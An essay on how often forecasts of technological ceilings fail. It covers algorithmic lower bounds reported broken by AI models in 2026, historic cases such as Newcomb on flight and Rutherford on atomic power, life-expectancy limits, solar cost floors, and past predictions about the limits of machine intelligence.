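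In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers in about *n* log *n* log log *n* steps. (Logarithms grow slowly; the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20.) Communications of the ACM reports that a version of this method is central to a standard software library, which still uses Karatsuba's and other methods for numbers below a few hundred thousand digits.

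Schönhage and Strassen also conjectured that the fastest possible method for multiplying two *n*-digit integers takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps. This means both that a method this fast exists and that no method is faster. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved the first claim in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (2021). The evidence for the second was weaker. The abstract of *Faster Integer Multiplication* (2009) calls the *n* log *n* optimum the prevailing conjecture, but the proof it mentions that no method can be faster holds only under "certain restrictive conditions".

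### What fell in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by an AI model. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists among them ways to multiply numbers and to compute the Fourier transform in fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Phones, medical scanners and fast multiplication methods all use the Fourier transform, which splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies.

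The new multiplication method takes about *n* × (log *n*)^(1 − ε) steps. In the first version, ε was 2⁻¹⁸², or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Even for numbers with 10⁸⁰ digits, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, that saves less than one part in 10⁵⁴. According to *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), outside contributors later checked a proof by computer and raised ε to 2^−14.38, which saves less than 0.03% for numbers of the same size.

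Harvey, one of the two mathematicians behind the previous record, nevertheless calls the improvement enormous in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). All the progress since 1971 had removed only a factor of log log *n*, and any fixed power of log *n*, however small, eventually outgrows that. Harvey adds that, unlike this result, most of the other surprising results in the release were at least expected to be true.

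Both views are reasonable, because a limit on how running time grows differs from a limit on practical speed. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) describes most of that autumn's new algorithms as "galactic", meaning their constant factors are too large for them to help at any practical size. Programmers could therefore still use *n* log *n* as a working limit after October, even though it had turned out not to be a theoretical one.

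Two other conjectures were disproved in the same month. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. The textbook methods take about *n*² steps for 3SUM and *n*³ for APSP, and many computer scientists believed that nobody could lower either exponent even slightly. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, using an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's model Claude.

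These savings are also tiny. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM reduces the count by about 1%, ignoring constant factors. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the count to halve.

The computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written down the reasons for believing these conjectures two years earlier, and published them unchanged in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, and another was his own opinion. He also regretted that 3SUM had no equivalent of the theorem that links the problem SAT to a large class of others.

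The failed attempts turned out to be weak evidence of a limit. The new algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers but skips the work that contributes only to unwanted entries in the result. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this approach unsuccessfully with other multiplication formulas, but it worked with one that Don Coppersmith had used in 1982.

Researchers had also shown that many other problems were at least as hard as 3SUM or APSP, which made the conjectures look well connected. But such a proof also gives a fast way to solve 3SUM or APSP once somebody solves the other problem quickly. The new algorithm solved one of these other problems, and the old proofs turned it into faster algorithms for both 3SUM and APSP. The links were therefore not independent evidence for the conjectures, since a single discovery could refute the whole group.

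Later in October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a certain kind of logical formula. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*cn*) time for some fixed *c* above zero. In OpenAI's method, the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave its own refutation, which the company also verified in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. The new methods still take far longer than any fixed power of *n*, so they leave open whether P equals NP.

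### Proved bounds and the methods they cover

For some of the disproved conjectures, a related lower bound had been proved. Those proofs are still correct, but they covered only restricted kinds of method. For APSP, mathematicians had proved that programs that only add numbers and pick the smaller of two need *n*³ operations. The new algorithm also does other things, such as counting triangles in a network by multiplying tables of integers. Chipmakers similarly got past the limit on a single exposure by using several exposures.

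The Fourier transform shows how much a restriction can matter. The usual model is a linear circuit, in which each gate takes two values, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, uses about *n* log *n* gates. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, notes that Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that *n* log *n* gates are necessary if no constant is larger than one. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI showed that the minimum is about *n* times the square root of log *n* if the constants can be any size. Morgenstern's proof implies that the faster circuits must use constants larger than one.

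One half of the proof constructs circuits with this number of gates, up to an extra power of the logarithm that can be made as small as anyone likes. The other half shows that a much smaller circuit could exist only if the Fourier transform had a simple structure that it lacks. The limit is therefore tight, unlike most of those Markov found for hardware. For a million samples, the logarithm is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the largest possible gain over the fast Fourier transform is a factor of four or five, ignoring constants. Maier expects engineers to keep using the fast Fourier transform because the model counts gates but not the time a real computer spends moving data.

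On the same day, OpenAI proved that experts had been too optimistic about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, writes that many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2, the lowest possible, since the answer alone has *n*² entries. By 2024 their best method had an exponent of about 2.371. OpenAI reached 2.25 in October and proved in November that no method can go lower. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes at least 2.8 million multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

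A bound's simplicity had been a poor guide to whether it was final. Gasarch thought 2.25 was a "pretty" enough number to be the true exponent, and it was. But *n* log *n* had looked just as plausible for multiplying integers.

Proofs have also confirmed some conjectured limits. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a conjecture by Leslie Valiant about the permanent, a number calculated from an *n*-by-*n* matrix. Valiant proposed in the late 1970s that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. The best known method takes about 2^*n* steps, far more than the minimum the proofs establish.

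| Problem | Limit many experts expected | Fastest growth known after the 2026 results | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers | *n* log *n* | slightly below *n* log *n* | *n*, the time to read the numbers |
| Fourier transform | *n* log *n* | about *n* √(log *n*) | about *n* √(log *n*), in linear circuits |
| 3SUM | *n*² | *n*^1.9992 | *n*, the time to read the list |
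| All-pairs shortest paths | *n*³ | *n*^2.9995 | *n*², the time to write the answers |
| Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices | *n*² | *n*^2.25 | *n*^2.25, in arithmetic circuits |
| Permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix | more than any fixed power of *n* | about 2^*n* | more than any fixed power of *n*, in arithmetic circuits |

A conjectured bound is a ceiling forecast, usually supported mainly by the fact that nobody has found a better method yet. A proved bound holds whether a human or a machine designs the method, but only within the model of computation it covers. The matrix bound, for instance, applies to circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers as single operations. As *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out, nobody has proved it for circuits that work on individual bits, as real computers do. Gasarch thinks it probably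 holds there too, but that is also a conjecture.

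## The record in other technologies, and how to count it

The best-known ceiling forecasts outside computing, about aircraft, rockets and atomic power, were all wrong. The forecasters published their reasons, so we can look for the mistaken assumption behind each forecast. But people remember these forecasts because they failed, so these cases do not show how often ceiling forecasts fail in general. Series of forecasts about a single quantity, such as life expectancy or the price of solar power, are better evidence, but still imperfect.

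### Newcomb on flight

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, argued that nobody could build a useful flying machine from known materials. His main reason, given in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), was the square-cube law. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four.

In an essay on flying machines first published in October 1903 and reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb imagines a flyer small enough to fit in a watch case that can carry one button. If the flyer weighs half as much as the button, its wings can lift a total of 1.5 buttons. At double the size, it weighs 4 buttons and can lift 6, so it can carry two. Doubled again, it weighs 32 buttons but can lift only 24, so it cannot leave the ground.

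The arithmetic is correct for machines of the same design flying at the same speed. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could change the design for larger machines, in effect by joining many small ones together. Newcomb agreed and limited the law to machines "on the same model throughout", but doubted that anyone could combine the small machines' forces.

In 1901 Newcomb had said that carrying a man would take a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 meters square and a millimeter thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Aluminum is nearly light enough, but a sheet that thin and wide would flop. In the 1903 essay he asked for a substance a hundred times as strong as steel together with some unsuspected force, or else a way to reverse gravity.

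The Wright brothers flew that December with wood, cloth, wire and a gasoline engine. Their aircraft got its stiffness from the shape of its structure, with two light wings braced against each other by struts and wires. Newcomb had also left gasoline engines out of his argument, considering only steam and electricity. He also thought that a pilot who slowed down to land would fall out of the air, although the Wrights had by then spent three seasons landing gliders.

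Newcomb's claim was about flying "long distances", so the Wrights' first flights, which lasted less than a minute, did not strictly refute it, but later flights did. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's "demonstration" against him.

### The *New York Times* on rockets

In January 1920 the Smithsonian Institution published a paper in which the physicist Robert Goddard calculated that a rocket could reach the moon. Two days later a *New York Times* editorial objected that a rocket's explosions could not speed it up once it had left the atmosphere, because it needed "something better than a vacuum against which to react". *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* reprints the editorial in full.

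A rocket pushes against its own exhaust. If a 100-kilogram rocket throws one kilogram of gas backward at 2,000 meters per second, it gains about 20 meters per second, with or without air around it. This follows from laws that Isaac Newton published in 1687. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, Goddard also showed in experiments in 1916 that a rocket works in a vacuum, and he described them in the paper that the editorial mocked.

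Unlike Newcomb, who had applied a real law too widely, the editorial writer got the law wrong. But the editorial's claim was narrower than its reputation suggests, because it allowed that a rocket might reach the moon if it was going fast enough when it left the atmosphere. The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the moon. Popular Science's *New York Times to NASA* (2009) reports that the correction credited "further investigation and experimentation" with confirming Newton's findings.

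### Rutherford on atomic power

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and newspapers had predicted boundless energy.

The objection was about efficiency. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, report the figures Rutherford gave in a later lecture. Splitting one lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electron volts, but only one proton in 100 million hits its target. If each proton carries a million electron volts, the machine uses about six million times as much energy as it releases.

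This reasoning assumes that an experimenter has to supply the energy for every reaction separately. In a chain reaction, each reaction sets off the next. Neutrons make this possible because they carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. The Russian physicist Lev Landau said in 1934 that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons, "one is all set". Chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium in December 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942.

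Whether Rutherford was wrong depends on which version of his remark we judge. *The Times* reported it without conditions, but in the version that Badash and colleagues quote, it applied only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In that form it was true. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) calls it perfectly reasonable in context, since proton beams remain a hopeless way to generate power. In January 1936 Rutherford named the exception, saying that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them with little energy. The same month, Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using their energy seemed.

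The forecast may not have been sincere. Backreaction cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a new weapon. Badash and colleagues provide some support for this. They report that around 1930 Rutherford told a senior British defense official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defense, though they find it hard to say whether this was a real intuition or idle chatter.

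### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted mistakes like these into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept where they lead. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons well from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke used Newcomb as an example of the first and Rutherford as an example of the second.

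Newcomb fits well. In the same essay where he ruled out a machine of cloth and wire, he speculated freely that scientists might one day control gravity, so he did not lack imagination. Rutherford fits less well because of the remark about slow neutrons.

The distinction matters when judging a forecast before the outcome is known. An outsider can catch a failure of nerve by redoing the calculation with other existing parts, such as a gasoline engine, but nobody can check for undiscovered facts this way. The forecaster can only make the claim conditional on present knowledge, as Rutherford did, and then it is little help in predicting the future. The same was true of the lithography forecast, which was qualified by the phrase "without some invention".

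### Ceilings on life expectancy

Demographers have published ceilings on life expectancy for about a century, so these forecasts can be counted. Life expectancy at birth is the average age newborns would reach if today's death rates at every age stayed the same throughout their lives. Because it is an average, a ceiling on it does not limit how long any one person can live.

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, tracked women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest figure each year. This record rose by a quarter of a year per year for 160 years, or about 40 years in total. They compared it with the ceilings that experts had asserted during that time. According to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (2020), the record passed these ceilings on average within five years of their publication. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin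 put the maximum life expectancy below 65, a level that women in New Zealand had already passed.

The forecasters made a mistake similar to the lithographers'. They could see that deaths from certain causes could not fall much further, but not which other causes would decline next. In the Los Angeles Times article *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*, Oeppen said there must be a limit somewhere, "but we're nowhere near it".

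This track record is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the ceilings concerned one quantity and a single steady trend broke them all. Ten broken ceilings of this kind are therefore not ten independent failures. An average time to failure also leaves out any ceiling that has not yet been broken. The trend has not been perfectly steady either, as the record value has risen more slowly since about 1960 than it did before.

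More recent research finds a wider slowdown. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, measured life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. They report these average gains, in days per year:

| Regions | Men, 1990s | Men, 2010s | Women, 1990s | Women, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest region each year | 64 | 96 | 56 | 48 |
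| Top tenth | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| Average of all regions | 101 | 65 | 72 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

Bonnet and colleagues think that further gains remain possible because progress slowed far more in the lowest regions than in the highest. The table supports this view for men but is less encouraging for women, since even the highest region gained only about half of the 91 days in a quarter of a year.

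A slowdown in life expectancy gains could mean that a biological limit is near, or that health has stopped improving for other reasons. Bonnet and colleagues link it to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, well below any plausible limit. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (2025) found that gains slowed after 2011 in every country it covered except Norway, though life expectancy also kept improving in Sweden, Denmark, Iceland and Belgium. The slowdown came as progress against heart disease and cancer faltered and people grew heavier. *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities* (2025) includes government austerity among the causes, and none of these factors is a fixed property of the human body.

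In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) forecast much slower gains in average lifespan for people born between 1939 and 2000 than for earlier generations. They trace more than half of the slowdown to death rates under the age of five. Falling child mortality was one source of past gains, and it is running out. Once almost every child survives, further gains have to come from preventing deaths at older ages, which adds fewer years per person. This limits how fast the average can rise, but it doesn't establish the age at which it will stop rising.

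*Are We Reaching the Limits of Homo sapiens?* (Marck, Antero and colleagues, 2017) still cites proposed limits on average lifespan of 85 to 95 years. Life expectancy for women in Japan passed 85 more than twenty years ago, while the 95-year limit remains untested.

### Maximum lifespan

The longest-lived person on record, Jeanne Calment, died in France in 1997 at 122. Life expectancy has risen since then, but nobody has broken her record. Researchers have proposed that individual lifespan is capped at 115 years, with Calment as an outlier, or at 125.

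Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, looked for such a cap in the records of 1,119 people who had reached 110. They found that the risk of death seems to stop rising after that age, with about a 48% chance of surviving each further year. At that rate, roughly one in 9,000 people who reach 110 will live as long as Calment did.

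This model has no ceiling, but each year added to the maximum age requires about twice as many people to reach 110. Since the number of 110-year-olds is growing, Pearce and Raftery put the chance that someone will break Calment's record by 2100 at over 99%. They give a 44% chance that someone will reach 128, and 13% for 130. The estimates rest on data from few people above 113, so they are weak evidence about what happens at 125.

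Average and maximum lifespan are easy to confuse. Even Pearce and Raftery describe the ceilings that were broken within five years as caps on human lifespan, although they were caps on the average. Anyone who made the same mistake in a count would wrongly list many broken ceilings on maximum lifespan.

### Cost floors for solar power

A cost floor, the inverse of a ceiling forecast, is a claim that a price will not fall below a stated level. Economists who model the energy system often include one. The cost of solar panels has fallen by a fairly steady percentage with each doubling of total production, and a modeler who extends that pattern far enough without a floor gets electricity that is almost free.

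Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, plotted the price floors in a range of models against actual solar prices, which had fallen below several of them. They also collected 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that amounted to a drop of about 80%, compared with about 23% under the average projection.

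The assumed cost floors explain only part of the gap. The modelers also underestimated how many panels people would install, and costs fall as production grows. Some floor must exist, since panels need materials, land and labor. The modelers' mistake was to assume costs were close to it, and to put a number on it without knowing where it was.

### Why lists of bad predictions mislead

Several of the most popular failed forecasts have no known source. Parkin (2011), in *Ah! The fog is lifting!*, found no evidence that IBM's president Thomas Watson ever predicted a world market for five computers, or that Bill Gates said 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody. Parkin also says the story that the head of the US Patent Office announced that everything had already been invented is a complete fabrication. He adds that Watson's supposed forecast would have been about right for a decade, given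 what computers cost.

People often drop the qualifications when they repeat genuine quotations. They usually quote Rutherford's "moonshine" without his reference to the means then available, and the editorial on Goddard without its admission that a rocket might reach the moon.

Even if its quotations are accurate, a list of failed forecasts is a poor guide to how often forecasts fail, because editors choose only forecasts that failed. If forecasters predict 100 ceilings and 80 hold, the failure rate is 20%, but a collection of ten failures would show a rate of 100%.

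Newcomb's forecasts show how correct predictions of limits get forgotten. The 1901 article also predicted that airships would not become ordinary carriers of passengers and freight, because an airship needs about a thousand times the bulk of a train with the same load. That was right, apart from a few years of Zeppelin service, but hardly anyone quotes it. Newcomb also sided with the scientists who had scoffed when Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain with dynamite.

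Such lists also leave out people who expected too much, including the rainmakers. In 1900 the chemist Henry Bolton wondered whether radium lanterns would soon light bicycles. In 1933 a remark by the president of MIT about particle accelerators led to the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force", but accelerators have never supplied any power. A reader who sees only the failed pessimists will conclude that optimistic forecasts are safer, without having seen how often they fail.

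### Ceilings that held

Perpetual motion is the clearest case of a ceiling that held. A machine that did work forever without fuel would violate the conservation of energy, so the limit is physical. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for such machines, or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube. Nobody had yet proved any of the four impossible. Physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s, and mathematicians proved the last of the geometry problems impossible in 1882.

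The Academy correctly inferred a limit from a long run of failures. Newcomb used the same geometry problems to argue that flight might be another wonder "long sought and never found", but that inference was wrong about flight, and later about 3SUM. A long run of failures is therefore a reason to look for a proof of impossibility, but it does not replace one.

Other ceilings have held largely for economic reasons. Airliners cruise at about 900 kilometers per hour, much as they did around 1960. Physics is part of the reason, because drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. But Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. It burned several times as much fuel per seat as an ordinary jet, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. No airline has offered supersonic flights since 2003. Processor clock speeds, limited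 by heat, are a similar case.

### What a fair count would need

To find out how often ceiling forecasts fail, a researcher would have to collect them without knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every one published in a particular journal over a set period. Each forecast would need a quantity, a level and a date, in the forecaster's own words and with any conditions. The researcher would also have to group forecasts that depend on the same trend, and treat a ceiling that has not been exceeded as undecided until its date has passed. Forecasts of rapid progress from the same journal would serve as a comparison.

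Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, came close to this for forecasts of progress. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Because the list was complete and dated in advance, nobody could pick out the hits or the misses afterward. Judges rated fewer than half of the forecasts as both correct and on time, and the misses included a forecast that people would be able to hibernate for months. In computing and communications, about 80% were correct and on time.

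Albright attributed the success of computing forecasts to steady trends in the underlying technology, which forecasters could extend. Forecasts of ceilings on life expectancy and floors under solar prices did badly under the same conditions. But neither Albright's list nor Oeppen and Vaupel's gives a general failure rate for ceiling forecasts, because Albright's contains no ceilings and Oeppen and Vaupel's covers only ceilings on life expectancy.

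## Forecasts that artificial intelligence would stop short

People have predicted limits to machine intelligence since before computers existed. Some forecasters said that no machine could ever do a certain task, while others said only that a particular method would stall. A single machine that does the task disproves the first kind of forecast, but the second kind can still be correct if engineers succeed with a different method.

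### Poe's proof that no machine could play chess

In the 1830s the showman Johann Mälzel toured America with the Turk, a mechanical figure that appeared to play chess by clockwork. Edgar Allan Poe watched it several times and argued in the Southern Literary Messenger in 1836 that a man was hidden inside. He was right about the man, but he also claimed that no machine could play chess and that this could be proved mathematically.

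History of Information's *Edgar Allan Poe Explains the Operation of von Kempelen's Turk* reprints Poe's argument, which compares the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Poe argued that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before. No chess move follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent may do anything, so he concluded that nothing in a machine could determine its next move.

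A chess machine only needs a rule of its own that picks a legal move in every position, even if the rules of chess don't force a particular one. The opponent's last move is more data for that rule. Always playing the first legal move in alphabetical order would meet this requirement, though the machine would lose. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Mechanical Turk (example)*, credits Poe with noticing that the enormous number of possible continuations makes chess hard to compute, but calls his argument "entirely wrong".

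Poe also argued that a real chess machine would win every game, because whatever principle let it play could be extended until it always won. He therefore expected a machine to be either unable to play or unbeatable. The chess programs of the 1950s proved him wrong, since they could play by the rules but played badly.

### The brain as big as a skyscraper

A 1954 estimate set a ceiling based on size and power. By that estimate, a computer as complex as the brain would not fit in the Empire State Building and would need the power of Niagara Falls to run it and the water to cool it.

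The arithmetic was reasonable for the computers of the time, which used vacuum tubes. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, had about 18,000 tubes and drew about 150 kilowatts, or about 8 watts per tube. A machine with one tube for each brain cell, then commonly counted at ten billion, would draw about 80 gigawatts, many times the output of the power stations at Niagara. The mistake was assuming that computers would keep using tubes. At the density IBM had reached by 2023, ten billion transistors fit into 30 square millimeters. A brain cell does far more than a transistor, but it also does far more than a tube, so this difference does not justify the estimate.

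In the early 1960s Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, cataloged objections to the idea of intelligent machines. One of his headings, "false extrapolation", describes the 1954 estimate well, because the estimate treats the limits of machines at the time as the limits of all machines. Armer also described a critic who would grant that a machine could think only if it proved Fermat's last theorem. No mathematician had proved it yet, so every living person would also have failed this test.

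Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported an estimate that an artificial brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. Burck put the brain at 10 billion cells, with an average of 100 connections each. At those prices, the cells cost $500 million and the connections $10 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the article's highest figure, the total is about $1 trillion, a millionth of the published estimate.

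Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that regularly beat him, gave Burck a different reason for doubt. He said too little was known about the brain's wiring, and he thought a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Nobody has built such a copy, so Samuel's forecast has held. But it concerned only copying the brain, and engineers have since built capable machines without doing that.

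### Dreyfus and the digital computer

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed early case that artificial intelligence was near its ceiling. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that early success was followed by unexpected difficulty throughout the field. A program at Los Alamos had played legal chess on a reduced board in 1956. Four years later, a more elaborate program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a usable system. Dreyfus also disputed the praise for a computer's proof about triangles. One expert had said that the greatest mathematicians had missed the proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who wrote around the year 300.

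Dreyfus thought these difficulties had a common cause. People notice things at the edge of their attention, separate the essential from the accidental, and cope with ambiguity. A digital computer, as he saw it, has to work through explicit facts one after another. A machine choosing a horse to bet on might need to know that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. It would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it excluded some, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. Dreyfus concluded that major progress in much of the field would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing example.

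In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a hostile reply, the leading MIT AI researcher Papert (1968) separated three claims that Dreyfus had run together: that a limit exists somewhere, that progress has stalled, and that the limit is near. Everyone can accept that some limit exists, but that doesn't help researchers unless they know where it is. A stall might only mean that computers were still small or that few people had worked on the problem. Papert also pointed out that human gamblers miss decisive facts, so the racing example proves only that a computer cannot be infallible. People fail that standard too, as they failed the one set by Armer's critic.

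Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. When a newsletter printed the game alongside his sentence, he objected that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence, but the same paper also forecast a limit when it said that "the boundary is near".

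Dreyfus's forecast failed for chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and later for Go, which he had put in the same class of problems. He made the forecast about digital computers, so it also covers programs that learn. A defender could say that his real target was programs made of hand-written rules, and the forecast would have aged better if he had limited it to those.

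### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 the British government's Science Research Council asked an outsider, the applied mathematician James Lighthill, to assess artificial intelligence research. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) named one general cause of the field's disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of facts grows, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster. A hundred facts can form 161,700 groups of three, while a thousand can form about 166 million.

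Chess shows why faster computers were not an easy remedy. Papert took 30 as a plausible number of legal moves in a typical position. At that rate, looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 30⁶, or about 730 million, sequences. A computer a million times faster could look only four moves further in the same time. This rapid growth is a mathematical fact, but it restricts only programs that try every combination. A program that considered six promising moves in each position could look almost eight moves further with the same increase in speed.

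Lighthill observed that programs succeeded only when people had supplied them with detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. He therefore expected specialized programs to improve and general ones to stay out of reach. He reported that people who had studied the work commonly believed that nobody in the 20th century would develop general systems able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge.

Lighthill gave a date for this forecast, and it proved correct, but some of his other judgments did not hold up. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten checks. He was discouraged that the best chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced club player, although seven years earlier Dreyfus had found none that could play even amateur chess. Deep Blue won its match at the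 end of the 25-year period Lighthill was considering.

He also suggested, without giving a date, that clever software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organize itself. The constraint he saw as binding assumed that people would have to supply the knowledge. Learning programs avoided this constraint by extracting knowledge from data, but he thought learning to recognize speech was feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits.

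The report may have helped make its own forecast come true. According to the introduction to an online edition, it caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued in other countries, so the report probably did little to make the forecast come true worldwide. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy questioned the report's evidence, noting that Lighthill listed many authors but cited no specific papers. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, whose reply appeared with the report, argued that Lighthill had misdescribed basic research on intelligence as a mere bridge between automation and the study of the brain.

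### Optimists who were early by decades

Dreyfus and Lighthill were both reacting to forecasts of very rapid progress. In 1957 Simon said there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years. Two are fairly easy to score. The other two were that computers would write music of aesthetic value and that most psychological theories would take the form of programs or statements about them. In 1964, with three years left, Burck found that Simon still stood by all four.

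| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra |
| Herbert Gelernter, 1960: machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Missed |
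| Marvin Minsky, 1964: a machine may hold a reasonable conversation | 1974 | The early 2020s |
| Minsky, 1964: computers will in many ways be smarter than people | 1994 | Too vague to score |
| Letters to Lighthill, 1972: an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge is possible | 1980s | Missed |
| Letters to Lighthill, 1972: machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence | 2000 | Missed |

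Minsky hedged his forecast about conversation, saying it might take five years if researchers worked hard, and "if we loaf, we may never have it". Several of the other forecasts were also stated as possibilities.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes on machine translation, explained that early progress had misled researchers because they had solved the easy problems first. They had solved many quickly and assumed that only a few remained. When those few proved difficult, the pessimists made the opposite mistake and took a temporary slowdown for a permanent limit.

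Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts also fail differently. An optimist who gives a date can get the date wrong and still be right about what is possible, as Simon was about chess. If a pessimist gives no date, the forecast can be refuted at any time but never confirmed. A tally that counts every miss equally would hide this difference.

### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

By 2022 most AI research used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked the field's reliance on it in his *Nautilus* essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). The essay opens with another failed forecast, from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, said deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training new ones. Marcus replied that not one radiologist had lost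 a job to it. Hinton's forecast was about accuracy rather than employment, but Marcus added that most specialists now thought the task harder than it had looked.

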